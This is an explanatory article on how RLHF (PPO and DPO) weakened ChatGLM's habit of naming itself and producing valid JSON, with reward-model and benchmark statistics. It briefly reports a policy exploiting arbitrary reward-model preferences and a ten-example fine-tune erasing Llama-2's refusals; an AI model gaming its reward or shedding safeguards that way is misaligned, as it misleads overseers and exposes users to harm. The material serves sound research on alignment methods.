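# Capability regression during ChatGLM's RLHF and the remedies Zhipu AI used

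## How ChatGLM was trained on human preferences

Training on human preferences improved the answers of ChatGLM, a family of Chinese and English language models, but made the models worse at some things they could do before. The developers added terms to the training loss (the number that training reduces) to preserve those abilities.

ChatGLM comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. According to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first chat model went online on March 14, 2023 with 130 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a version with 6.2 billion was released for free download the same day. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, April 2024) describes the preference training of ChatGLM3-6B, from the third generation of the small open models, and the larger ChatGLM-32B. Zhipu used the results in its public website and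 phone apps, so even a fault that looked minor in the laboratory could reach many users.

### From written answers to a reward model

The pipeline starts with a pretrained model, which can continue any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developers train it to reproduce written answers to prompts, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a written answer, and $\pi$ the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. SFT minimizes

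$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.3. Every token counts, down to a closing bracket or the name in a sentence of self-introduction.

Zeng and colleagues report that the developers wrote most of the prompt-and-answer pairs for the first ChatGLM models themselves. Zhipu later combined in-house annotation with data from third parties. The later training stages start from the finished SFT model, $\pi_0$, and use a frozen copy of it as their point of comparison.

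Hou and colleagues argue for following SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its answers score higher on a learned measure of human preference. Good written answers are expensive and get harder to produce as models improve, they argue, while it is easier to say which of two answers is better. The order of steps follows InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*: written answers, comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

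Zhipu chose prompts to reflect the demands of real applications and sorted them by intention to ensure that every category had enough. A classifier then removed prompts that had an unclear aim, a garbled meaning or no possible answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number. Annotators compared two answers to each prompt and picked the one they preferred, based on helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness covered accuracy, logical consistency and whether the answer met every requirement of the prompt; grammatical errors and unnecessary mixing of Chinese and English counted against it. A safe answer contained no harmful, toxic or needlessly controversial content. After Zhipu removed ties and circular preferences, the reward model's data contained 221,866 comparisons, with an average of 2.4 turns per dialogue and 268 tokens per answer.

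Hou and colleagues give two accounts of where those answers came from. In their introduction, both answers in a pair come from the SFT model, while their data section mentions various chat models and sampling strategies. The second account fits better with their aim of a reward model that can assess diverse answers. The difference matters because, if both answers came from the SFT model, both would probably contain the same correct name for the model, and a choice between them would give no information about names.

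The reward model is a copy of the SFT model that Zhipu trained further, so that it gives any answer a single score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. With $y_w$ for the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model in effect assigns a probability of 88% to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. The comparisons therefore determine the relative scores of two answers to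 the same prompt, but not their absolute level.

People also tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to favor length rather than quality. To counter this, Zhipu grouped the pairs by the difference in length between their two answers, then balanced the number of pairs in each group where the longer answer won and where it lost.

In 65% of comparisons from a held-out test set, the 32B reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. The 6B model did so in 59%, and chance would give 50%. Some of the shortfall is noise that no reward model could remove, because people don't agree perfectly either (the labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, on different data). Still, the reward model is only a rough measure of human preference, and the next stage of training optimizes hard against it.

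### PPO and the KL penalty

Zhipu's main algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online method, meaning it trains on fresh answers from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. In each iteration, it generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a small update to the parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and the update depends on how far an answer's reward is above or below that estimate.

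Before training, Zhipu had the model generate several answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers varied in score by less than a set margin. If the answers to a prompt all score about the same, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them.

Maximizing the score alone would be a mistake, since the score is only an estimate of what people like. PPO training therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a cost on the policy for giving its sampled answers probabilities different from those of the SFT model. The penalized reward in Hou and colleagues' paper is

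$$r(x,y_g) = r_\phi(x,y_g) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_g \mid x)}$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt and $y_g$ the answer that the policy generated.
- $r_\phi(x,y_g)$ is the reward model's score for that answer.
- $\pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its trainable parameters $\theta$, gives the answer.
- $\pi_0(y_g \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen SFT model gives the same answer.
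- $\beta$ is a constant that sets how much departure from the SFT model costs.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 3, the policy is 100 times as likely as the SFT model to produce it, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and the final reward is 2.54. If the policy is less likely than the SFT model to produce an answer, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they match.

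*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the usual reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Neither reason is about preserving particular skills. The penalty did not fully preserve the SFT model's skills, even though it kept the policy close to that model, so Zhipu added a supervised term alongside it, a next-token-prediction loss on written answers. Zhipu also changed the reward by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

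Zhipu AI trained the policy and critic for about 600 to 800 iterations, both with a learning rate (which scales each parameter update) of 1e-6. Hou and colleagues report that a 32B model required 8 or 16 servers for two to three days. Each server had eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 64 or 128 processors. Generating answers took more than 80% of the training time because the model has to run once for every token.

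### DPO, with pairs from the reward model

That overhead is the main argument for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an offline method that trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhipu used DPO as a simpler alternative to PPO and counts both as RLHF.

DPO comes out of the same problem that PPO tries to solve. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of a high reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and the best possible policy for that goal has an exact formula:

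$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the SFT model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But one can turn the formula around and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

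The reward model's loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. With the policy under training in place of the ideal one, what remains is a loss that needs no reward score at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

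At the start, the policy equals the SFT model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for each pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model in the denominators, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and the formula has no separate KL penalty.

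The original DPO method uses pairs labelled by people and is designed to avoid the need for a reward model. Zhipu kept its reward model and used it to build the pairs, choosing answers to the same prompt with different scores. Zhipu could therefore produce as many pairs as it had prompts for, without having people label them, but the reward model's errors became training labels. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in score probably lowers the error rate below the 35% of the test set, but DPO still cannot learn from differences between answers that the reward model doesn't detect.

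DPO trains much like SFT, without the slow generation step, because all the answers exist beforehand. Hou and colleagues give no learning rate or step count for it. They use the same symbol, $\beta$, for the KL penalty, the constant in DPO and the weight of the supervised term, though the three need not be equal, and they give no value for any of them.

### Alignment tax and capability forgetting

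An alignment tax is the loss in other abilities that comes with training a model to follow human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used the term to describe how InstructGPT, after preference training, did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation task. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) similarly defines the tax as forgetting abilities gained in pretraining.

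Zhipu uses "capability forgetting" to mean that abilities present after SFT become weaker after RLHF. ChatGLM got worse at calling itself by its name and at producing valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Comparing it with the pretrained model wouldn't reveal the first problem, because a pretrained model hasn't yet been trained to call itself ChatGLM.

Hou and colleagues also write of capabilities "shifting", which may be a better word than "forgetting" because "forgetting" can mean two different things. An ability can be erased, so that nothing in the parameters supports it any more, or it can still be present but no longer used by default. Suppose a program asks for JSON, and a model returns a valid JSON object with a friendly sentence in front of it. The program would reject this reply just as it would reject one from a model that could no longer close a bracket, and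 both failures would lower a benchmark score by the same amount.

The usual way of measuring forgetting has this blind spot built in. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average benchmark score of the reference model minus that of the trained one:

$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

This is perfectly reasonable as a measure of how much worse the outputs got. It contains nothing about why.

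To tell whether a model has lost an ability or just isn't using it, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether the ability comes back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining came at the end of training on the new people. Since the retraining did not contain the tested facts, the model must still have stored almost all of the facts it seemed to have lost.

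Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by changing only the prompt. For questions that a model had once answered correctly but now got wrong, they searched for a meaningless string of characters to append. This recovered over 90% of the correct answers. The evidence is weaker because they searched for a separate string for each question and targeted the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation. This may have produced some answers that the model could not have reached on its own.

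Training can also erase knowledge, and a single run can both hide and erase it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that recall of old facts collapsed, partly returned while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly and permanently declined. A single test during the collapse would have suggested that the old facts were lost. They conclude that accuracy at one point in training cannot show whether knowledge is gone or hidden.

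None of these three experiments used preference training, so they show that a large drop can come mostly from a model not using abilities it still has, but not that ChatGLM's did. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for classifying ChatGLM's failures. It separates what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. The missing name is a failure of default behavior, and the broken JSON is a failure to follow a format. Neither is obviously a loss of underlying ability, but Hou and colleagues report no recovery test that would settle the question.

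Whether an ability is lost or only disused makes little difference to a user who needs valid JSON, but it matters more for the repair, because a disused ability can come back with very little data. Zheng and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta. Fine-tuning on ten examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero, and fine-tuning on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

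## Which abilities fell, and by how much

Hou and colleagues give an example of the lost name but not of the invalid JSON. When a user asked "who are you?", the SFT model gave its name as ChatGLM, while the RLHF model called itself "an AI assistant". The paper introduces these two losses with "including", so Zhipu may have seen other failures that it doesn't describe.

The answer "an AI assistant" is true, but Zhipu trained the model to give a different one. A user who asks the question probably wants to know whose product the model is, so the vague answer does mild harm. Invalid JSON is worse because a program has to read it. If a travel site asks the model to turn a customer's message into `{"city": "Beijing", "days": 3}` and the model leaves out the last brace, the site's software rejects the whole reply, although a person would still understand it. Hou and colleagues mention semantic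 analysis and answer extraction as practical tasks that depend on this format. At a failure rate of 1%, a service that makes 100,000 such requests a day would get 1,000 replies it cannot use.

Hou and colleagues report two losses in ability but publish no failure rate for either, so the size of the losses is unknown outside Zhipu. They also don't say how many prompts they tried, which model size failed, or whether the training method was PPO or DPO.

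This is a pity, because the measurement is easy to make. A few lines of code can check whether 1,000 replies are valid JSON, without a human or a language model to judge them. If the share of invalid replies rose from 1% to 3%, the difference would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of the error from testing on a limited number of prompts), and hard to attribute to chance.

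The paper's abstract uses the much broader term "catastrophic forgetting". Checking whether anything that broad happened requires the general tests, which Zhipu ran mainly to measure improvement.

### Scores on AlignBench

The main test was AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of 683 open-ended questions in eight categories. A team from Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI and other institutions collected questions from an online chat service and from researchers, then discarded the half that three existing models, including ChatGLM, answered best (Liu, Lei and colleagues, *AlignBench*, 2023). GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10, with the reference counting as an 8.

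Hou and colleagues tested ChatGLM3-6B and ChatGLM-32B after SFT, and again after DPO or PPO. The table gives the scores and the number of questions in each category. The question counts come from Liu and colleagues.

| Category | Questions | 6B SFT | 6B DPO | 6B PPO | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 4.80 | 5.64 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
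| Advanced Chinese | 58 | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.08 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 |
| Fundamental language | 68 | 5.21 | 4.94 | 5.28 | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 |
| Mathematics | 112 | 2.71 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Writing | 75 | 6.72 | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 6.55 | 7.29 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Role play | 116 | 6.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Logic | 92 | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
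| Overall | 683 | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

The overall score rose in every case, by 0.22 to 0.38 points. It is the mean of two averages, one for mathematics and logic and one for the other six categories, so mathematics makes up a quarter of it. With this weighting, mathematics accounted for about 0.18 of the 0.22 points that DPO added to the small 6B model's score.

Despite an overall gain, scores fell in 10 of the 32 comparisons between an SFT score and a later one in the same category, and rose in the other 22. The largest drop was in advanced Chinese, which covers Chinese culture, history and characters, where the 6B model fell from 5.17 to 4.60 after DPO. The same model fell from 5.21 to 4.94 in fundamental language (tasks like text classification and information extraction) and from 4.02 to 3.81 in logic. At 32B, professional knowledge fell from 7.47 to 7.27 with both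 DPO and PPO.

RLHF does not appear to have damaged reasoning in general, since mathematics and logic did not drop together at either model size. Mathematics rose in three of the four comparisons and stayed flat in the other, going from 5.87 to 5.85 under PPO at 32B. Logic fell slightly at 6B under both methods and rose at 32B under both, going from 5.42 to 6.02 under PPO.

Hou and colleagues conclude that their reward model suits creative writing but has limitations in mathematics and logic. The 32B scores fit that conclusion reasonably well, since the largest gains are in open-ended questions and role play, but the 6B scores fit it badly. PPO raised the 6B model's mathematics score by 0.86 points, twice its gain in writing, and lowered its role play score. Its mathematics score of 3.57 is still poor, however, on a scale where the reference answer gets 8.

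### How much of this is noise

Most of the drops are so small that a few questions could produce them. Under DPO, the 6B model lost about 19 points in total across 92 logic questions. Three answers falling from a score of 8 to 2 would account for nearly all of that loss.

To do this more carefully, one needs the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores on the same questions:

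$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $s$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. Hou and colleagues don't report $s$. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, on many tests with right and wrong answers, the variance of the difference between two models is about the same as the variance of one model's own results. If this also holds for scores from 1 to 10, an $s$ of around 2.5 points seems plausible, though this is a guess.

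With that value, the standard error is 0.33 points for advanced Chinese, 0.30 for fundamental language, 0.26 for logic and 0.22 for professional knowledge. The largest drop, 0.57 points in advanced Chinese, is 1.7 standard errors, and the other nine drops are each less than one. The usual threshold for taking a difference seriously is about two standard errors, and with 32 comparisons, one or two would probably exceed it by chance even if no ability had changed.

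A rough guess about $s$ is enough. For the drop in logic at 6B to reach two standard errors, $s$ would have to be about 1.0, which would mean that the two models scored nearly the same on most questions. The drop in advanced Chinese is less clear, since it would reach that threshold if $s$ were 2.2. The formula may also understate the standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that standard error bars are usually too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and no AlignBench category has more than 124.

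Professional knowledge fell by 0.20 points under two different methods, but both drops are measured from the same SFT score, so they are not independent evidence of a regression. If the SFT model happened to do well on those 124 questions, both later models would appear to have got worse.

Zhipu generated all the ChatGLM answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Without random sampling, the same model should give the same answers in a second run, but its score still depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test.

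Category scores can also shift when the model stays the same. In Hou and colleagues' table, the January 2024 version of GLM-4, a later and stronger Zhipu model, scored 8.53 in role play and 8.27 in writing on the earlier version of AlignBench. Zeng and colleagues reported scores of 8.05 and 7.88 for the same model on AlignBench 1.1, which has improved reference answers. The new references must explain part of these differences, but the differences are larger than nine of the ten drops above.

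These limits also apply to other benchmarks. MT-Bench, an English benchmark judged by a language model, has 80 questions, about as many as one AlignBench category. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compared its rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. The two rankings had a correlation of 89.9%, but agreed only 22.6% on a measure that takes uncertainty into account. A test of this size can separate a strong model from a weak one, but is much less reliable for separating two versions of the same model.

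### The GPT-4 judge and longer answers

More questions would shrink the sampling error, but they wouldn't fix errors that the judge makes every time. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings of answers from eight models. The average scores per model had a correlation of 0.998 with the human averages, but the models ranged from GPT-4 to a weak 7B Llama model, so their order was easy to get right. On pairs of answers to the same question, GPT-4 picked the same winner as people about 75% of the time, excluding ties. The correlation per model was lowest in advanced Chinese, at 0.869, so there is most reason to doubt the judge in the category where ChatGLM's scores fell most.

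The better-known problem is length. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work which suggests that GPT-4 gives higher scores to longer answers, even when the extra text is redundant. RLHF lengthened the 32B model's answers from an average of 305.6 tokens after SFT to 410.9 with DPO (up 34%) or 379.6 with PPO (up 24%), and Hou and colleagues concede that this might partly explain the gains in creative writing. In AlignBench, GPT-4 rates several aspects of an answer separately, which should reduce the bias, but Liu and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

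Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on a language-model judge's raw scores produce too many false positives, because they treat the judge's bias as a real difference between the things it judges. Researchers can correct for this by having people score some of the same answers and using those scores to estimate the bias. Hou and colleagues report no such correction, so even a gain of several standard errors, like the 1.21 points that DPO added on open-ended questions at 32B, could be partly due to answer length.

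A scoring bias toward longer answers can hide a regression. DPO made the 6B model's answers 67% longer, from 255.3 tokens to 427.5, but its scores still fell in three categories. If GPT-4 rewarded the extra length, the real losses were larger than those in the table.

In Hou and colleagues' own figures, the 6B PPO model gave shorter answers than the SFT model (237.4 tokens versus 255.3), which contradicts their statement that all their RLHF models gave longer ones. The 6B PPO model still has the best overall score of the three 6B models, so longer answers can't explain its gain.

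### What people preferred

Zhipu also had people compare the 32B SFT and PPO models on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 in each of eight subjects. Two annotators chose the better answer to each prompt or declared a tie. Hou and colleagues report the results as shares, and every share for a subject is a multiple of 1/50, so readers can recover the counts.

The last two columns of the table give PPO's margin, which is its share of wins minus that of SFT, and the standard error of that margin. With $p$ for the share of prompts that PPO won and $q$ for the share that SFT won, the formula is

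$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p + q - (p-q)^2}{n}}$$

For mathematics, $p$ is 0.16, $q$ is 0.14 and $n$ is 50, which gives 0.077, or about 8 percentage points.

| Subject | PPO wins | Ties | SFT wins | Margin (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 20 | 26 | 4 | 32 | 9 |
| Role play | 21 | 21 | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 18 | 25 | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Programming | 11 | 36 | 3 | 16 | 7 |
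| Semantic extraction | 15 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Multilingual | 16 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Logic | 10 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 35 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| All subjects | 119 | 222 | 59 | 15 | 3 |

Overall, the PPO model won 30% of the comparisons and the SFT model won 15%. The 15-point margin has a standard error of 3 points, which is solid evidence that people preferred the PPO model's answers.

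In mathematics, PPO won on 8 of the 50 prompts and SFT on 7, with the rest tied. PPO's lead is about a quarter of one standard error, so Hou and colleagues overstate it when they call the improvement "barely significant". A range of two standard errors either way runs from 13 points in favor of SFT to 17 in favor of PPO. The result in logic, 10 wins to 8, is about as uninformative. These figures give no reason to think that PPO harmed the model's reasoning, but the samples were too small to detect a modest harm.

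The rules for ties make this worse, because Zhipu told annotators to be lenient in calling ties so that a win would mean a clear advantage. A small decline in quality would be counted among the 35 ties in mathematics. A tie can also mean either that both answers were right or that both were wrong, so nobody can work out either model's accuracy from these results.

Semantic extraction, or pulling particular information out of a text, is probably the subject closest to the JSON problem. PPO won 15 prompts in this subject and lost 10. This doesn't show that the JSON failures were rare or harmless, because Hou and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 prompts, if any, asked for JSON.

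The improvement in programming looks real. It surprised Hou and colleagues, who say their reward model has trouble spotting errors in code. They attribute the improvement to the prompts, which mostly ask for practical guidance, such as how to set up Anaconda on Linux. A model can get better at giving such guidance without getting better at writing working programs.

Across the two evaluations, the 32B model improved only slightly in reasoning, if at all. Its performance in mathematics barely changed, and the human comparisons provide little support for its gain in logic on AlignBench. I would not call that a regression, and the paper doesn't establish a general loss of reasoning at either size.

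### The tests that are missing

Hou and colleagues give no scores from before and after RLHF on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or HumanEval (short programming tasks). These scores would have been easy to get and would have been better evidence, because the answers are either right or wrong and a judge's preference for long answers doesn't affect the results. MMLU is also large enough to reveal quite small changes.

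The training details in the ChatGLM-RLHF paper cover the learning rate, the number of iterations and the reference reward, but not whether the tested models were trained with the supervised term. The drops on AlignBench could therefore be what remained after this remedy or what RLHF causes without it. In either case, we can't tell from the scores how well the remedy worked.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the missing scores for a later model, GLM4-9B, before and after reinforcement learning. The SFT model scored 71.4% on MMLU. After PPO with a 9B reward model and four sampled answers per prompt, it scored 71.0%. With a 32B reward model and sixteen answers per prompt, it scored 69.4%. GRPO, a related algorithm without a critic, left the score at 71.4% with the same reward model and number of answers. If the test used all of MMLU's almost 16,000 questions,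 Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 2-point drop after PPO is well outside it.

PPO can slightly reduce a ChatGLM model's general knowledge, a kind of loss that AlignBench is too small to show reliably. The same training raised scores in competition mathematics, science questions and code, but this doesn't show that the April 2024 models made similar gains. The later reward model was also trained on labels that marked mathematics and programming answers as correct or incorrect, while the earlier one was trained only on human preferences.

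In the June 2024 report on the GLM-4 family, Zeng and colleagues credit RLHF with reducing unwarranted refusals, unsafe answers, the mixing of Chinese and English in one reply, and incoherence over several turns. They don't mention any ability that RLHF weakened, and they don't compare any model before and after RLHF.

One reported result does bear on structured output. On a test of whether a model's function calls have the right structure, ChatGLM3-6B scored 62.18 and the newer GLM-4-9B-Chat scored 80.26, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 82.14. Zhipu's small models evidently got much better at writing output for programs within a generation, but the newer model also had different pretraining and more parameters, so the improvement can't be attributed to any change in RLHF.

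## Why the KL penalty was not enough, and what the next-token-prediction loss adds

ChatGLM stopped giving its name despite the KL penalty, and Hou and colleagues suggest two possible causes. RLHF may train different aspects of the model than SFT does because its prompts are different, and the reward model may be unable to judge details as small as a name. A few sentences later, they attribute the forgetting to the difference in data, though they report no test of either cause.

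The right fix depends on the cause. If identity questions were missing from the RLHF prompts, Zhipu could add some. But if the reward model scores "an AI assistant" higher than "ChatGLM", adding those questions would make the problem worse, because PPO would then train the model on the bad scores.

### Prompts missing from RLHF

PPO generates answers only to the prompts in the RLHF set, $\mathcal{D}$, and the KL penalty is computed only on those answers. If "who are you?" is not in $\mathcal{D}$, the policy's answer to it can change completely without increasing the penalty. This can happen because the same parameters produce every answer, so an update that improves a travel plan can also affect how the model introduces itself.

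Identity questions may well have been missing from the prompt set, because Zhipu dropped prompts whose sampled answers all got similar scores. An SFT model that nearly always says "I am ChatGLM" would produce such answers.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, calculate how far a change spreads to an absent prompt in a simplified model. Their policy first picks a strategy $z$ and then writes an answer. It has a fixed internal representation of each prompt, and training changes only how those representations lead to strategies. For an absent prompt $x'$ and training prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the probability of a strategy after training is

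$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

The exponent $c(x',x_i)$ measures how much the representations of the two prompts overlap. It is 0 for unrelated prompts and 1 for identical ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect ChatGLM. Suppose the model has two strategies, giving its name and speaking generically, and the SFT model gives its name with probability 0.98 when a user asks who it is, which is odds of 49 to 1. On each of ten RLHF prompts, training raises the probability of the generic style from 20% to 80%, which divides the odds of the name by 16. If each prompt has an overlap of 0.1 with "who are you?", together they also divide the odds there by 16, and the probability of the name falls to 75%. With an overlap of 0.2, it falls to 16%.

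The KL penalty helps a little in this calculation, because a larger $\beta$ would shrink the shifts on the ten prompts and therefore the spillover. But the penalty doesn't respond to the spillover itself. Real networks also change their internal representations during training, so the formula explains a mechanism but doesn't predict how much capability ChatGLM lost.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same criticism of the KL penalty and prove what a better one would have to measure. Suppose an old task has a reward whose values span a range $B$, and answers are at most $H$ tokens long. Then the change in average reward on that task is at most

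$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on the old task's prompts. A small divergence on the new prompts guarantees nothing unless the two sets of prompts are similar. Even the right measurement gives a weak guarantee in practice. For a JSON answer of up to 100 tokens that either passes or fails, $\bar{D}$ has to be below 0.000002 before the formula rules out a loss of more than one percentage point.

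Their experiments help isolate the problem of missing prompts because the rewards came mostly from checking answers, not from a learned model of human preference. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence. At 4 billion parameters, a KL penalty on the current task raised the final average accuracy across all five from 48.46% to 52.15%. At 2 billion, the penalty lowered that average from 44.29% to 42.32%. Results for single tasks varied much more. On a navigation task, the penalty raised final accuracy from 15.26% to 32.72% in the larger model and lowered it from 17.10% to 4.41% in the smaller one.

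Some evidence suggests that a KL penalty on the new prompts should reduce forgetting elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting follows the KL divergence from the starting model, regardless of the training method. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that the relationship had an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), with the divergence measured on the new task's data. However, Luo and colleagues cite *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) among the work in which the KL penalty itself had little effect on how much a model retained.

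These findings are compatible because a model that changes less overall usually loses less on average, but an average over broad tasks can hide the loss of a very narrow habit, such as ChatGLM giving its own name. The KL penalty probably did reduce forgetting in general, which would be consistent with the mostly small drops on AlignBench, but it did not specifically protect that habit.

### When the wrong answer scores higher

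Including a prompt in RLHF only helps if the reward model scores the answers to it sensibly. Zhipu's reward models had test accuracies of 65% at 32B and 59% at 6B, and they did only slightly better on the comparisons they were trained on, at 68% and 64%. If the models had memorized that data, the gap would be much larger, so the errors probably come from noisy labels or from differences between answers that the models can't detect. Hou and colleagues also see a limit to how much scale can help, since the 32B model scored only six points higher than the 6B model on the test set.

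Other reward models now do better on public tests. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest agreement with human choices was 94% and 84% on two versions of the RewardBench benchmark. Those tests contain different comparisons from Zhipu's, so the percentages don't measure the same thing. Zhipu's 65% is also an average, so its reward model could have been right about ChatGLM's name every time or never.

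A reward model with a high average can also have strange preferences between equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues used Skywork V1, a leading reward model, to score several answers to a question asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored lower than Jack Sock, a wrong answer that got −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a policy can learn from and exploit such arbitrary differences.

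"I am ChatGLM" and "I am an AI assistant" could easily be a pair like this. Both are true, and the annotation criteria that Hou and colleagues describe don't mention names, so an annotator might reasonably prefer either. A reward model that scored impersonal phrasing slightly higher in general would be enough to cause the regression, even if it made no choice that Zhipu's annotators would call a mistake.

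Hou and colleagues' explanation doesn't distinguish between a reward model that fails to detect a detail and one that scores it the wrong way. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of both. A reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

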